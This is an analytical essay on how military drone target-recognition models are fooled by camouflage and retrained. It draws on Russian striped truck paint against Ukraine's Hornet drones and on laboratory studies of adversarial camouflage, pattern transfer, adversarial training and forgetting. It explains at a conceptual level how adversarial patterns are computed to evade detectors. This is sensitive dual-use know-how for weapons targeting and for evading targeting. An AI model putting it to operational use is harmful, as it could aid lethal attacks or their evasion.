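The brigade's model would also need a larger update and a new certificate of safety and ethical use every year. Cruickshank and Kohtz allow 180 hours for this, or about four and a half weeks for one person. They warn that the real number "could vary wildly" because nobody has yet done all these tasks together. All their figures are estimates, meant mainly to show that maintenance takes time.

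They also think a model would need retraining whenever a unit moved into different terrain or wanted to find different objects, which could happen several times in one operation. At seven working days each time, the brigade's small team would soon fall behind. The study recommends training soldiers to do the routine retraining and leaving certification to contractors. Soldiers would be cheaper and nearer to the people who see the model fail.

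### Updating a list of radars

Air forces do a related job when they update a threat library, the stored list of known radars that an aircraft's radar-warning receiver compares with incoming signals. The list includes details such as each radar's frequency and the interval between its pulses. A jamming pod may use a similar list to select its response. When an enemy radar changes, specialists analyse a recording of the new signal, edit the list, test it and load it onto the aircraft. US Air Force specialists reprogrammed jamming pods for Ukraine's F-16s in 2024.

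Adding an entry to a radar library leaves the other entries unchanged, and an engineer can read the new entry to see exactly what has changed. It still needs testing, since it might also match a friendly radar. Retraining a classifier shifts many weights at once and could affect any target it knows. It also generally requires many varied pictures, while a library entry can be made from a few good recordings. However, a classifier may recognise a slightly altered tank without any update, whereas a strict library would miss a radar whose signal had moved outside the stored limits.

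### Would these times hold under fire?

In an exercise, the organisers know where they laid the dummy mines, so engineers can find them in the sonar images and label them straight away. In wartime, engineers may have to send a diver or a camera to check each suspicious object. The drones' cameras could help when the water is clear, but a buried or well-disguised mine might still need a closer look.

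There would also be fewer examples to test with. If a retrained model finds 18 out of 20 new mines, its measured success rate is 90 per cent, but the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 70 to 97 per cent. With 180 out of 200, the range narrows to about 85 to 93 per cent. These ranges assume that each picture is an independent test, which isn't true of twenty pictures of the same mine. A commander may have to choose between using a model that nobody has properly tested and waiting while the old one keeps missing mines.

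Poor communications would slow both the pictures coming back from the field and the retrained model going out. The 50-megabyte model would take about seven minutes to send at one megabit a second, but about 11 hours at 10 kilobits a second, even if the link never dropped. Sonar pictures and video can be far larger. Cruickshank and Kohtz expect data to move at least once every 24 hours, either over army networks or on removable drives carried with supplies. In July 2026, John Babick wrote in CIMSEC's *Future Tech* that one of a destroyer officer's main questions is whether onboard AI will work when the satellite link drops. A model stored on the ship can keep running without the link, but it can't get updates that way, so it will keep making the same mistakes.

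Some of the data may never reach the engineers. When the Maven team tried to build a model for finding submarines, it discovered that the hard drives on the Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft were wiped after every mission. The Navy eventually agreed to supply the data. Combat makes this problem worse, because a drone that runs into an unfamiliar threat may not come back. Bomber Command had the same difficulty in 1943, when most of its evidence about night fighters came from crews who had survived them.

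Some of this work would go faster in wartime because people would work longer hours, commanders would accept more risk, and a new mine in a busy strait would get top priority. The fast data platforms that Ukrainian forces use show that a country at war can organise this work on a large scale. But the Navy's six days measure only how long it takes to get a new model back to operators when the system is already set up and the relevant data has been identified. Before those six days began, a boulder-shaped mine might have been in the sonar records for weeks, labelled as a rock.

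## How fast does the cycle run in Ukraine?

The radio links and navigation systems on Ukrainian drones can go out of date in one to three months, according to an officer who works with them. Comparable figures for the drones' target-recognition models are not public. The clearest attempt to fool those models was the black-and-white paint that appeared on Russian supply trucks at the end of May 2026, three to five months after Ukraine began hunting the trucks with modified drones. Neither army appears to have published evidence of whether the paint saved any trucks or how long Ukraine took to retrain a model to recognise the painted trucks.

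### Stripes on the supply roads

The officer serves in the First Corps Azov of Ukraine's National Guard and spoke anonymously to TWZ for *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*. His unit modified the engines and radio links of small fixed-wing attack drones to extend their range from about 50 kilometres to 250. Supplies are more concentrated that far back. A car near the front might carry 40 litres of fuel, while a tanker deep in the rear carries several tons. Russia also cannot guard every road in such a large area. The unit began tests in early winter and sent the modified drones into combat in January or February 2026.

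President Zelensky said on 5 May that strikes more than 20 kilometres behind the front had quadrupled between February and April, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026). RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, reports 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May. BBC News' *Ukraine using AI drones to strike vital convoys supplying Russian troops* (2026) reports that journalists confirmed footage of at least 14 strikes in one week late that month.

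On 30 May, Defense Express reported on a Russian KamAZ truck with black-and-white stripes, according to UNITED24 Media. Two days later, *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) described at least two patterns, one with roughly straight zebra stripes and another with a swirling, leaf-like design. Both covered most of the truck, including the wheels.

The stripes and the swirl are not evidence of a completed countermeasure cycle. Two days is far too short for Ukraine to have retrained its models, for the Russians to have noticed that stripes had stopped working, and for someone to have painted the swirl in response. The US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL suggested in early June that the patterns might already be evolving, but it is more likely that different workshops were painting trucks in their own way or that the army was trying several designs at once.

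The figure of three to five months is also rough. Strikes were much rarer in January than in May, so Russian commanders may have needed only a few weeks to respond once their losses became serious. They also tried defences that did not depend on fooling a machine. According to the Azov officer, they hung nets deep in their own territory and posted people with shotguns every 50 metres along critical roads.

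### How long can one pattern last?

Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks the paint may work better than many people expect, but says any one paint job has "a brief shelf life". He told RFE/RL that painted trucks no longer look like the classifier's training images. A person can easily recognise them, but engineers have to retrain the classifier on thousands of pictures of painted vehicles. The Russians can then change the paint, and the cycle starts again.

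How long a disguise works depends partly on how fast engineers can collect those thousands of pictures. Suppose they need 3,000 and can get ten usefully different frames from each truck a drone films. If drones film 20 striped trucks a day, collecting the pictures takes 15 days. If they film two a day, it takes 150. A rare disguise may therefore last longer than a common one, though it protects fewer trucks. Engineers could shorten the wait by digitally adding stripes to existing pictures.

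Ukraine needed very little time to notice and diagnose this deception. Russian bloggers posted photographs of the striped trucks on Telegram and explained what the paint was for. The German U-boat command, by contrast, took about seven months to recognise the threat from a new Allied radar. Distributing a retrained model may also be easier than for the US Navy's mine-hunting drones. An attack drone normally flies once, so a unit constantly needs new drones and could load the latest model onto each one before launch.

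Testing would be harder to rush, because civilians use the same roads. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, warns in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) that a model trained too heavily on one pattern may flag similar ones, such as a logo on a civilian vehicle. But Newdick points out that engineers could train drones to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. If that worked without too many false alarms, a striped truck would be in more danger than a plain green one.

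Humphreys's cycle also requires the Russians to know when to repaint. They captured a Hornet, one of the main drones in the campaign, but did not get the software that makes it work, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics*. Without the software, they cannot run photos of a truck in different paint schemes through the model to find out which ones it misses. They have to judge a paint scheme by their losses on the road, which also depend on weather, traffic and how many drones Ukraine launches.

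The Russian military channel Two Majors tested the camouflage on the AI systems Perplexity, Gemini and Grok, which easily identified the truck and recognised that it was camouflaged, according to Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color* (2026). The channel concluded that the Hornet drone's simpler software would identify the truck too. This doesn't follow, because the AI systems run on large computers and could examine a still picture, while a drone has to process moving video on a small chip.

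A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian government programme for military technology, told RFE/RL that the Russians were "continuously testing new camouflage, and we are continuously adapting too", but would not discuss specifics. Continuous adaptation could mean that engineers install a new model every night, or only that someone is always working on the next one. Without the dates on which a retraining began and ended, outsiders cannot calculate how long the stripes stay effective.

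The Azov officer was more specific about other equipment, telling TWZ that a GPS signal or a set of radio frequencies might work today and be useless in a month, and that everything could change in three months. The one-month figure is close to McCue's estimate that the average advantage in the U-boat radar contest lasted one to two months. But the officer was speaking loosely, and about radios and navigation rather than recognition models.

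### Who picks the target?

Fooling a drone's classifier matters only to the extent that the drone relies on it. The Hornet is a polystyrene drone with a wingspan of about two metres, made by the American company Perennial Autonomy at a reported cost of $6,000. Ukraine has used it since spring 2025, according to *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026). RFE/RL gives spring 2026, but the earlier date fits better with an Azov officer's statement that his unit had been receiving Hornets for almost a year.

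In a typical attack, the drone flies along a road while its software looks for vehicles in the video. The screen shows the types of target detected, and the operator chooses one. The drone then locks on and dives without further steering. Shumlianskyi says the drone locks on from an average distance of 300 to 500 metres. At its cruising speed of 100 to 120 kilometres an hour, it covers that distance in about 9 to 18 seconds.

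Stripes are more likely to hinder the search for a target than the dive towards it. Once the operator has chosen a truck, the software can follow that patch of the image from frame to frame without classifying it again. Bold stripes might even make the truck easier to follow.

An operator watching one drone's video closely can spot a striped truck without a prompt from the classifier. An operator supervising several drones may depend on those prompts and could easily miss a truck that is in view for a few seconds. If a drone has lost its link and is searching alone, a truck that the classifier misses will probably escape.

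It is not clear how often Hornets search alone. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, says in Modern Ghana's report that the drone can select a target without a connection to its pilot, but that AI's precise role remains unclear. Perennial Autonomy declined to comment. Ukraine's defence ministry says operators fly the drones at first and onboard systems take over navigation and targeting in the target area, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026). Brave1's spokesperson, by contrast, said a person always authorises the strike.

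The Azov officer's account partly reconciles these statements. He said that the whole process could happen without a person, but that his unit's policy was to leave the decision to the operator. If other units do the same, the stripes mostly keep prompts from reaching the operator, and an attentive operator can make up for some of the missing ones. Units will have less of this protection as they launch more drones per operator.

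### Did the paint save any trucks?

Ukrainian officers dismissed the stripes. Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a drone regiment, said on 3 June that his crews would hit "these zebras, ostriches, rhinos", according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026). The Azov officer said Russia had no effective countermeasure yet but did not rule out one appearing within a month or so. Several Russian bloggers also doubted that the paint would help. None of them gave hit rates for striped and plain trucks, and a Ukrainian officer would have good reason to call the paint useless even if it worked.

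Strike videos can't settle the question either. Ukrainian units publish footage of trucks they hit, but they have nothing to publish when a drone passes a truck without detecting it. Even complete records might not be enough at first. Suppose drones hit 130 trucks in a month when 5 per cent of trucks had stripes. If the paint made no difference, they would hit six or seven striped trucks on average. If it halved the risk, they would hit three or four, and the difference could easily be luck.

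A drone with only daytime cameras is the most likely to miss a striped truck, because paint may do little to hide the engine's heat from a thermal camera. The Hornet normally has two daytime cameras, though Shumlianskyi mentions Russian reports of a trial thermal camera from early spring 2026. Ukraine's defence ministry says its software compares shape, surface texture and heat to tell real equipment from decoys.

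In July, Humphreys's group, the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, was still explaining why the stripes might work, without field results. In *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), the group also noted that remote operators were still flying the drones, but it expected AI to take over more of the work.

### The tyres on the bombers

Russia had already covered aircraft with old tyres, probably to confuse weapons that find a target by comparing a camera's view with a stored image. A satellite picture from August 2023 shows a Tu-95 bomber at Engels air base with tyres laid over its wings and fuselage. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that "a lot of computer vision models" had difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings.

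Moore made her remark thirteen months after the picture, which suggests that some models still had this weakness long after the tyres became public knowledge. It does not show that the tyres protected bombers for all that time, because she was talking about models in general and did not mention any Ukrainian missile that had missed. According to Newdick, she was also concerned that programmers could spend a lot of time on one pattern and gain very little once a new one arrived. Tyres are a good example, since a ground crew can rearrange them in minutes.

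Recognition probably matters more for trucks than for bombers. A missile can fly to the coordinates of a parked bomber even if its camera fails to identify the aircraft. A moving truck has no fixed coordinates, so a person or a machine has to recognise it.

### Terabytes of video, but who labels it?

Ukraine has a large supply of images for retraining target classifiers. It has more than 9,000 drones in the air, which collect many terabytes of footage a day, according to Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*. The government gives developers access to some of its data through two platforms, Brave1 Dataroom and Avengers Labs.

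More than 100 Ukrainian companies have access to the Dataroom, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence (*Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*). The Dataroom offers ordinary and thermal images taken in different weather and at different times of day. But the ministry's description mainly covers aerial targets, such as Russia's Shahed attack drones, so the Dataroom is probably more useful for building interceptors than for finding trucks.

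Avengers Labs is more relevant to the stripes because it has millions of labelled frames from combat flights, including pictures of tanks, artillery and air defences. Partners can train models on the platform without direct access to sensitive information. *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that Britain signed an agreement on 24 August 2026 that gives it access to the platform, and was considering using the data for target identification. The first two joint projects, however, are on fibre-optic sensors and low-power AI chips.

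Ukraine has already used Avengers Labs to train a system that processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. The defence ministry says the system detects 70 per cent of all targets in real time. A successful disguise could easily go unnoticed in that average. If one target in a hundred had stripes and the system missed every one of them, its detection rate would fall only from 70 per cent to 69.3.

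Developers complain less about the amount of data than about its condition. One who builds drones for the National Guard under the name Walrus told Euromaidan Press that the difficulty was getting enough properly labelled and cleaned data. He said that preparing the data and training on it were the most expensive and time-consuming part of developing a good model. Others said that battlefield data varied greatly in quality, and much of it is scattered across units and databases. Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, put more weight on quantity and partly credited his system's performance to training on millions of videos.

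For a new disguise, Walrus's complaint seems more accurate. An archive with millions of frames of green trucks may contain no striped ones, so someone has to find and label new examples from recent flights. The number of drones filming the roads this week therefore matters more than the size of the archive.

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study based on dozens of interviews, also found that recognition models need continual updates from the battlefield as the enemy improves its evasion. It reports that Ukrainian companies prefer small models trained on small datasets, which run on cheap chips and are quick to retrain. The companies can get some of the data from social media, where the first pictures of the striped trucks appeared, but they would need to supplement photographs taken from the roadside with views from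 the air.

According to CSIS, AI software can also counter decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye. This makes it hard for a truck to hide from both a classifier and a human operator. Green paint and netting help against the operator. Bright stripes may help against the classifier, but they make the truck easy to spot for anyone watching the video.

### What changed after 2025

A year before the stripes appeared, there would have been little point in using paint to fool drone software. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) found that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale. One Ukrainian manufacturer, who had tested machine vision for almost two years, called the technology "raw". It had trouble following moving targets, and the cameras on small front-line drones could not recognise anything at 500 metres. Ukraine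 was also short of computing power and AI specialists.

The same manufacturer said that automatic guidance normally worked on fixed-wing drones flying longer distances. This exception mattered much more in 2026, because the Hornet is a fixed-wing drone. Jamming had already pushed pilots towards AI by November 2025. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Reuters, 2025), one pilot said he could not have hit an apparent tank 20 kilometres away without AI guidance. The Institute for the Study of War later described the mid-range strikes as helping to open a new phase of the war.

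The 2025 assessment was therefore right about the small drones of its time, but its description of AI drones as a limited experiment is out of date. Its warning about specialists may still apply. The defence ministry wants computer vision on every front-line drone, and each new type of drone, camera or target adds to the work of keeping the models current. Russia also has far more reason than in 2025 to look for patterns that fool the models.

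## Can training get ahead of the next disguise?

Training can prepare a recogniser for some disguises before it encounters them. In a Dutch study, training on synthetic images of camouflage recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to real camouflage. Retraining can also defeat a pattern computed to fool an earlier version of a model, though a deceiver who can study the new version may be able to compute another that partly works.

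### Practising on made-up camouflage

An army that expects a new disguise can't photograph it yet. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), most of them at the Dutch research organisation TNO, added camouflage to existing photographs instead. They started with 360 photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles, 24 for each of 15 types, and used a generative model that edits photographs from written instructions to add foliage, netting or multispectral covers. Multispectral covers are meant to hide a vehicle from thermal cameras and other sensors as well as from the eye.

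The researchers looked for mistakes in the edited pictures, such as gun barrels that had grown or disappeared. They then trained a detector on a mix of three-quarters original and one-quarter edited pictures, and tested it on real photographs of camouflaged vehicles. They scored it by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds the vehicles, names the right type and marks their positions accurately.

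With the edited pictures, the detector's score rose from 56.8 to 69.9 on camouflaged vehicles and from 86.6 to 87.7 on uncamouflaged ones. The benefit depended heavily on the type of cover.

| Cover | Vehicle types tested | Test photographs | Score without edited images | Score with edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foliage | 7 | 93 | 54.1 | 74.2 |
| Netting | 7 | 141 | 60.4 | 74.8 |
| Multispectral | 4 | 69 | 75.4 | 70.9 |

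The image editor had probably learned from many pictures of branches and nets but very few of multispectral covers, and the covers it produced looked unrealistic. The 4.5-point fall is about as large as the variation between repeated training runs, so the edited pictures may have made no difference. After the researchers tuned the editor on 14 real examples, the multispectral score rose to 76.5. It reached 79.8 when they also used edited pictures for half of the training set, but the overall score on camouflaged vehicles fell to 64.9.

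Without this method, engineers might need thousands of pictures, instead of 14, to train a classifier on a new disguise. But someone has to photograph the disguise first, so the method helps engineers recover quickly from a new disguise rather than prepare for it. Only the results for foliage and netting fully show preparation, because in those cases the editor worked from a written description alone.

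Drawing black bars across the training pictures, a much cruder method, also raised the overall score, from 56.8 to 62.6. Nearly half of the improvement from realistic camouflage may therefore have come from practice at recognising partly hidden vehicles, which doesn't require anyone to guess what the enemy will do. That practice might help less against painted stripes, which change how a truck looks without hiding any of it.

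The test was also easier than a drone's job because most of the vehicles were close to the camera and plainly visible. The hard part was telling similar tanks and howitzers apart, whereas a drone flying along a road has to find the truck first. The study tested only one detector, so the gains might be different on the small models that run on drones.

This kind of training could save most of the time spent collecting pictures of a disguise, as long as someone has thought of the disguise and an editor can draw it. Zebra stripes on a truck should be easy to draw, so engineers could have added them to their training pictures before any Russian truck had them, if anyone had thought of it. They would still have had to test the model and get it onto the drones, the step that held up Germany's answer to chaff.

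### How a pattern can fool a detector

Adversarial camouflage leaves a vehicle in full view, unlike branches and nets, which hide parts of it. It covers the vehicle with a pattern computed to make a detector miss or misidentify it. To compute the pattern, a program keeps the detector's weights fixed and adjusts the colours on the vehicle's surface to increase the detector's error, averaged over many views. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce that error.

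A person usually sees a car with a strange paint job. The detector relies on many small cues of colour, edge and texture, and the pattern disturbs enough of them to push the score for "car" below its reporting threshold. The stripes on Russian trucks may be only a guess at such a pattern.

In a simulator, camouflage can defeat a detector almost completely. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, put a computed pattern on a simulated Audi and tested it against YOLOv3, a widely used detector. The detector's average precision, the same sort of score for a single type of object, fell from 90 to 2. At ground level it still scored about 13, partly because the pattern left the tyres bare, which suggests that the Russians were right to paint the wheels too. From 20 degrees above the horizon or higher, it scored zero,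 which matters for drones because they look down at their targets.

### Does the pattern work on other models?

A deceiver rarely has a copy of the enemy's model, so he usually computes the pattern on a public detector and hopes that it works on others. Researchers call this carryover from one model to another transfer. It is the closest laboratory measure of whether a pattern will still work after an update, because an updated model is a slightly different model doing the same job.

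The car patterns transferred well between ordinary detectors. The one Liang's group computed on YOLOv3 cut the scores of five other detectors from at least 90 to between 6 and 28. *R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) also used YOLOv3 and cut the scores of five other detectors from between 57 and 74 to between 2 and 25. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) computed one pattern on four detectors together. It brought a detector's confidence below 50 per cent in 77 per cent of simulated pictures for those four, and in 80 to 82 per cent for detectors not used to make it.

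These results probably overstate how well the deception would work. All the detectors that Lou and Liang used had learned from COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, so they may well share weaknesses that a military model trained on secret drone footage might not have. Lou and colleagues also tried their pattern on two foundation models, large models trained on very broad collections of data. It lowered one model's score only from 90 to 74 and the other's from 94 to 67. Larger and more varied training may give real protection, but such models are hard to fit on a cheap drone's chip.

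Research on clothing comes closest to testing a disguise against a series of detector updates. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from Germany's Fraunhofer institute IOSB, restricts its patterns to fixed sets of printable colours, so they look rather like ordinary army camouflage. The researchers computed the patterns on one YOLO version 10 model and tested them on models from versions 9 to 12. Average precision for detecting people fell by an average of 37 points.

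Newer versions were not reliably safer. The most resistant model, from version 9, lost 18 points, but another version 9 model lost 50. An observer who replaced one with the other would have greatly changed how well the enemy's camouflage worked, without knowing that it existed. *VFACamou* (2026), another study of clothing, found similar variation. Its pattern hid people from the detector it was made for in 93 per cent of cases, and from seven others in between 40 and 96 per cent.

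Transfer is therefore mainly useful for predicting whether a pattern will survive updates that engineers make for other reasons, such as to make the model faster or adapt it to a new camera. A pattern could last through several of these. When engineers retrain because of the pattern, they add pictures of it to the training set, so its success against models that weren't trained on it is weak evidence of whether it will fool the retrained one.

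A computed pattern also has to fool the people watching the video. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a study funded by the US Army Research Laboratory, describes camouflage that makes vehicles resemble something in the scene, such as trees or grass, while also lowering the detector's score. It reduced average precision by at least 47 points on detectors it was not designed for. Volunteers judged it a better match for the chosen surroundings than the results of two older methods. But the researchers didn't ask them whether they could spot the vehicle, so we don't know whether a drone operator would miss it.

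### From the simulator to a toy car

Patterns get weaker when researchers print them. Liu's group covered a 1:18 model vehicle with printed film, and the success rate fell by about ten points, to between 66 and 73 per cent. Lou's group used a 1:24 model car, on which YOLOv3 scored 91 without their pattern and 28 with it. In simulation, the pattern had reduced the score to 2.

Lou and colleagues also printed the pattern from Liang's study. In their simulator it lowered YOLOv3's score to about 12, but on the model car the score averaged 56. It was 23 in normal light, 64 in strong light and 82 in low light, where the pattern barely worked. Lou's team was promoting a newer method and may not have got the best out of the older one, but that would not easily explain why the scores varied so much with the lighting. A pattern with this weakness might protect a truck in moderate light and expose it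 in bright sun or at dusk.

The cameras in Lou's test were 20 to 50 centimetres from the model car, equivalent to about 5 to 12 metres at full size. A Hornet drone typically locks on from 300 to 500 metres. At that distance the fine detail of a pattern blurs, but detectors also do worse on small targets, so it is hard to say whether distance helps the disguise or the detector. Fang's group used aerial photographs but edited the vehicles on a computer. For their physical test, they projected patterns onto small 3D-printed models.

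Real paint also fades and gets dirty. In the Fraunhofer study, changing a pattern's colours while keeping its shapes removed most of its effect. The researchers did this only on a computer, but a few weeks of mud might have a similar effect on a painted truck. The pattern could then stop working without any effort by the observer, and the deceiver might not realise that the trucks needed washing.

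### What happens after the detector is retrained?

Most of this research stops once the pattern has fooled a detector. None of the vehicle studies by Liang, Lou, Liu and Fang reports retraining the detector on the study's own pattern and testing again. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) did something close to this with person detectors in *PBCAT*.

They used adversarial training. While the detector is learning, a program repeatedly computes small changes to the pictures that would fool the current detector, then trains it to give the right answer anyway. As the detector changes, so do the alterations it is trained on. Li's version combined conspicuous patches on objects with faint changes across the whole picture, because training on patches alone gave almost no protection against patterns covering a person's clothes.

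The table gives average precision for an ordinary detector and a hardened one. The patches in the first two rows came from earlier research and were computed on the ordinary detector. For the other three rows, the researchers computed a new pattern against each detector, with full access to it.

| Pattern | Ordinary detector | Hardened detector |
|---|---|---|
| Old patch, first type | 31.7 | 90.9 |
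| Old patch, second type | 54.4 | 86.3 |
| Fresh patch | 37.3 | 77.6 |
| Fresh clothing texture | 0.2 | 60.2 |
| Fresh clothing in camouflage style | 0.3 | 56.4 |

The hardened detector scores about 95 with no patch, and both old patches barely lowered that score, even though it had not been trained on them. This is good evidence that training can prepare a detector for a new pattern, at least when the pattern resembles the attacks used in training.

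The new patterns did better, but they no longer made people undetectable. Whether the observer has "largely recovered" at a score of 60 depends on the job. A camera that has a person in view for a minute gets many chances to detect them, while a drone may have a truck in view for only a few seconds.

The deceiver also needs the new model to make a fresh pattern this good. When Li and colleagues computed patches on one hardened detector and tried them on another, the second detector still scored between 60 and 83. Capturing a drone with its software intact would therefore be valuable, but so far the Russians appear to have captured a Hornet without intact software. Keeping the model secret should lengthen the renewal gap because the deceiver has to experiment with less information, though secrecy alone doesn't make a disguise fail.

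Adversarial training worked less evenly on other detector designs, and one hardened model scored only 17 against the first clothing texture. Even so, it did much better than the ten other defences the researchers tested, most of which are meant to clean suspicious areas out of a picture or filter the model's internal signals. None of the ten scored above 6 against fresh clothing patterns designed to get past them. An observer who installs one of these defences might detect targets well for a while, then lose almost all of that ability when the deceiver recomputes the pattern.

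The hardened detectors took 38 to 48 hours to train on eight graphics processors. That is longer than the minutes or hours a small update takes, but short compared with the time needed to test and distribute a military model. Engineers could also do this training before the enemy has tried any disguise. Hardening lowered the detectors' ordinary accuracy on real photographs of people by less than one point.

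If the same result held for vehicles, a hardened model could make many computed patterns fail on the day they appeared. The patterns that survived would protect fewer vehicles from the start. It is far from certain that the result would hold, because people and trucks look different and Li's scores come from computer tests. However, the researchers also ran the detector on four videos of people wearing real adversarial clothes, and it found them in most frames.

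### Learning the new disguise, forgetting the old

Every update also risks undoing an earlier one. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* by introducing four kinds of attack one after another, using CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures of things such as cars, birds and cats.

The model was first trained against one attack, a faint added noise, and classified 69.7 per cent of the attacked pictures correctly. Its accuracy was only 2 per cent under a second attack, which slightly warped each picture. Further training on warped pictures alone raised that to 54.5 per cent, but accuracy fell to 45.5 per cent under the first attack and from 91 to 81 per cent on untouched pictures.

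The third attack was another kind of noise. Training on it restored the model's performance against the first attack, probably because the two are similar, but accuracy on warped pictures fell from 54.5 to 11 per cent. By the end of the fourth round, that accuracy was 4 per cent, close to where it had started.

If retraining makes a model forget an old disguise, a deceiver could bring that disguise back. Suppose trucks have striped covers, and the observer retrains on stripes. The trucks switch to spotted covers, the observer retrains on spots alone, and the model forgets the stripes. The deceiver can return to striped covers the same day, so the renewal gap is zero. Two designs are enough to continue the cycle for as long as the observer retrains only on the latest one. German radar engineers had a different version of this problem when a change of frequency upset their device for seeing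 through chaff, but at least the crew could see that it needed retuning.

Dai and colleagues reduced the forgetting by mixing old attacks into each round of training and by penalising the model when an attack moved its scores far from those for the untouched picture. With both methods, accuracy on warped pictures after the fourth round was 58.5 per cent instead of 4 per cent. Each update took around three hours. Training a new model from scratch on all four attacks with the most thorough method took 61 hours and did slightly better against the worst attack for each picture.

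Stein's detector also kept its accuracy on plain vehicles, as long as most of its training pictures were originals. Forgetting seems manageable if an observer stores examples of every past disguise and tests each update against all of them. The danger is greatest when engineers must update a model quickly, with a few hundred pictures of the new disguise and no time to assemble the old ones. These experiments don't show how badly a military model would forget, because telling a bird from a car in a tiny picture is very different from finding trucks.

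The same study defines a "grace period", during which a model may do worse against a new attack before it has to recover. This is close to the useful life of a deception, but it starts only when the defender learns of the attack, so it excludes any time the model was failing unnoticed.

### Hours to compute, days to paint

A computer can produce a pattern much faster than an army can use it. Each step of Liang's calculation took about 0.14 seconds on one graphics processor, so three passes through the 20,000 training pictures, at one simulated picture per step, would take about two hours and twenty minutes. Fang's method, once trained, produced an edited picture in seven or eight seconds, but that picture shows only one side of one vehicle and is not yet a design that someone could paint on it.

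Painting takes far longer. In an invented example, an army has 1,200 trucks and can paint 100 a day, so the job takes 12 days. Each truck returns to the road as soon as it is dry. Suppose the observer installs a retrained model seven days after the first truck is painted, which is about the time Cruickshank and Kohtz allow for an ordinary update. The pattern then stops working before the painters have finished. The first 100 trucks get seven days of protection, the next 100 get six, and so on, until the last 500 get none. The average is 2.3 days per truck.

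If the observer needs 60 days instead, the average is more than 54, and the slow painting hardly matters. A faster observer therefore shortens each deception, and if it recovers fast enough, painting the whole fleet is no longer worth the trouble, however good the pattern is or however quickly someone can compute the next one.

The army could do better by hiding the painted trucks until all of them were ready. Each would then have the full seven days, but the army would have to manage without many of its trucks until then. Matching the paint to the surroundings would be even harder because, as Fang's group points out, a moving vehicle would need continual repainting.

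If the enemy retrained its classifier often, removable covers would work better than paint, because an army could print several sets in advance and change them overnight. But it would have to choose the patterns before knowing what the next version of the classifier could recognise, and training it on many kinds of pattern might make several sets useless at once.

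## Who notices that a machine is being fooled?

So far, it is usually a person who notices that a machine is being fooled. Automatic tests can warn that a picture looks unfamiliar, but in recent experiments they missed many of a model's mistakes and flagged many pictures that the model had classified correctly.

When chaff filled German radar screens in July 1943, the operators knew at once that something was wrong, even if they could do little about it. A detector that misses a painted truck returns the same empty result as it would for an empty road. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) treats predicting such silent failures as a separate task from making the detector more accurate.

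A decoy causes the opposite mistake. Russia has painted outlines of aircraft and submarines on its bases to lure missiles onto empty concrete, according to RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*. A detector fooled by a painted aircraft would report a real one. Its score depends on how well the image fits the patterns the model learned in training, so a good imitation can score as high as a real aircraft.

### Strikes and empty roads

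Attacking a decoy usually exposes it, because pictures taken afterwards show, for example, a hole in the concrete and no burnt aircraft. Attacks reveal much less about disguises, because an undetected truck leaves no wreckage to examine. The first sign of a disguise may be, for example, that drones detect 60 trucks a day on a road where they used to detect 100, while the troops it supplies seem to have as much ammunition as before. Even then, some of the trucks may have moved to another road.

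A person can look for missed trucks by checking frames in which the model found nothing. Suppose one such frame in 200 contains a striped truck. If a reviewer checks n frames at random, the chance of coming across at least one striped truck is

1 − (1 − 1/200)ⁿ

If one frame in 200 contains a striped truck, a reviewer who checks 600 frames has a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. At five seconds a frame, the check takes 50 minutes. If only one frame in 10,000 contains a striped truck, the reviewer needs about 30,000 frames for the same chance, which takes more than 40 hours. A rare disguise could therefore go unnoticed for a long time even if people check regularly.

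This calculation optimistically assumes that the reviewer spots every truck. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) cites a simulated closed-circuit television watch in which two thirds of operators missed an important event in the area they were watching. Experienced operators did no better than novices. Short checks of selected frames should be easier than hours of continuous watching, but someone has to include frames that the model classified as empty.

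### When two sensors disagree

A second sensor can expose a disguise that works only on the first. Reifschneider studied how a port might use a camera and radar to watch for explosive drone boats. In computer tests under ordinary viewing conditions, a printed pattern on the hull hid the boat from the camera's detector in up to 29 per cent of attempts. Radar would still track the boat, and a track with no matching boat on camera is a good reason to raise an alarm. In 420 attempts, the patterns never made the detector label a hostile boat as harmless.

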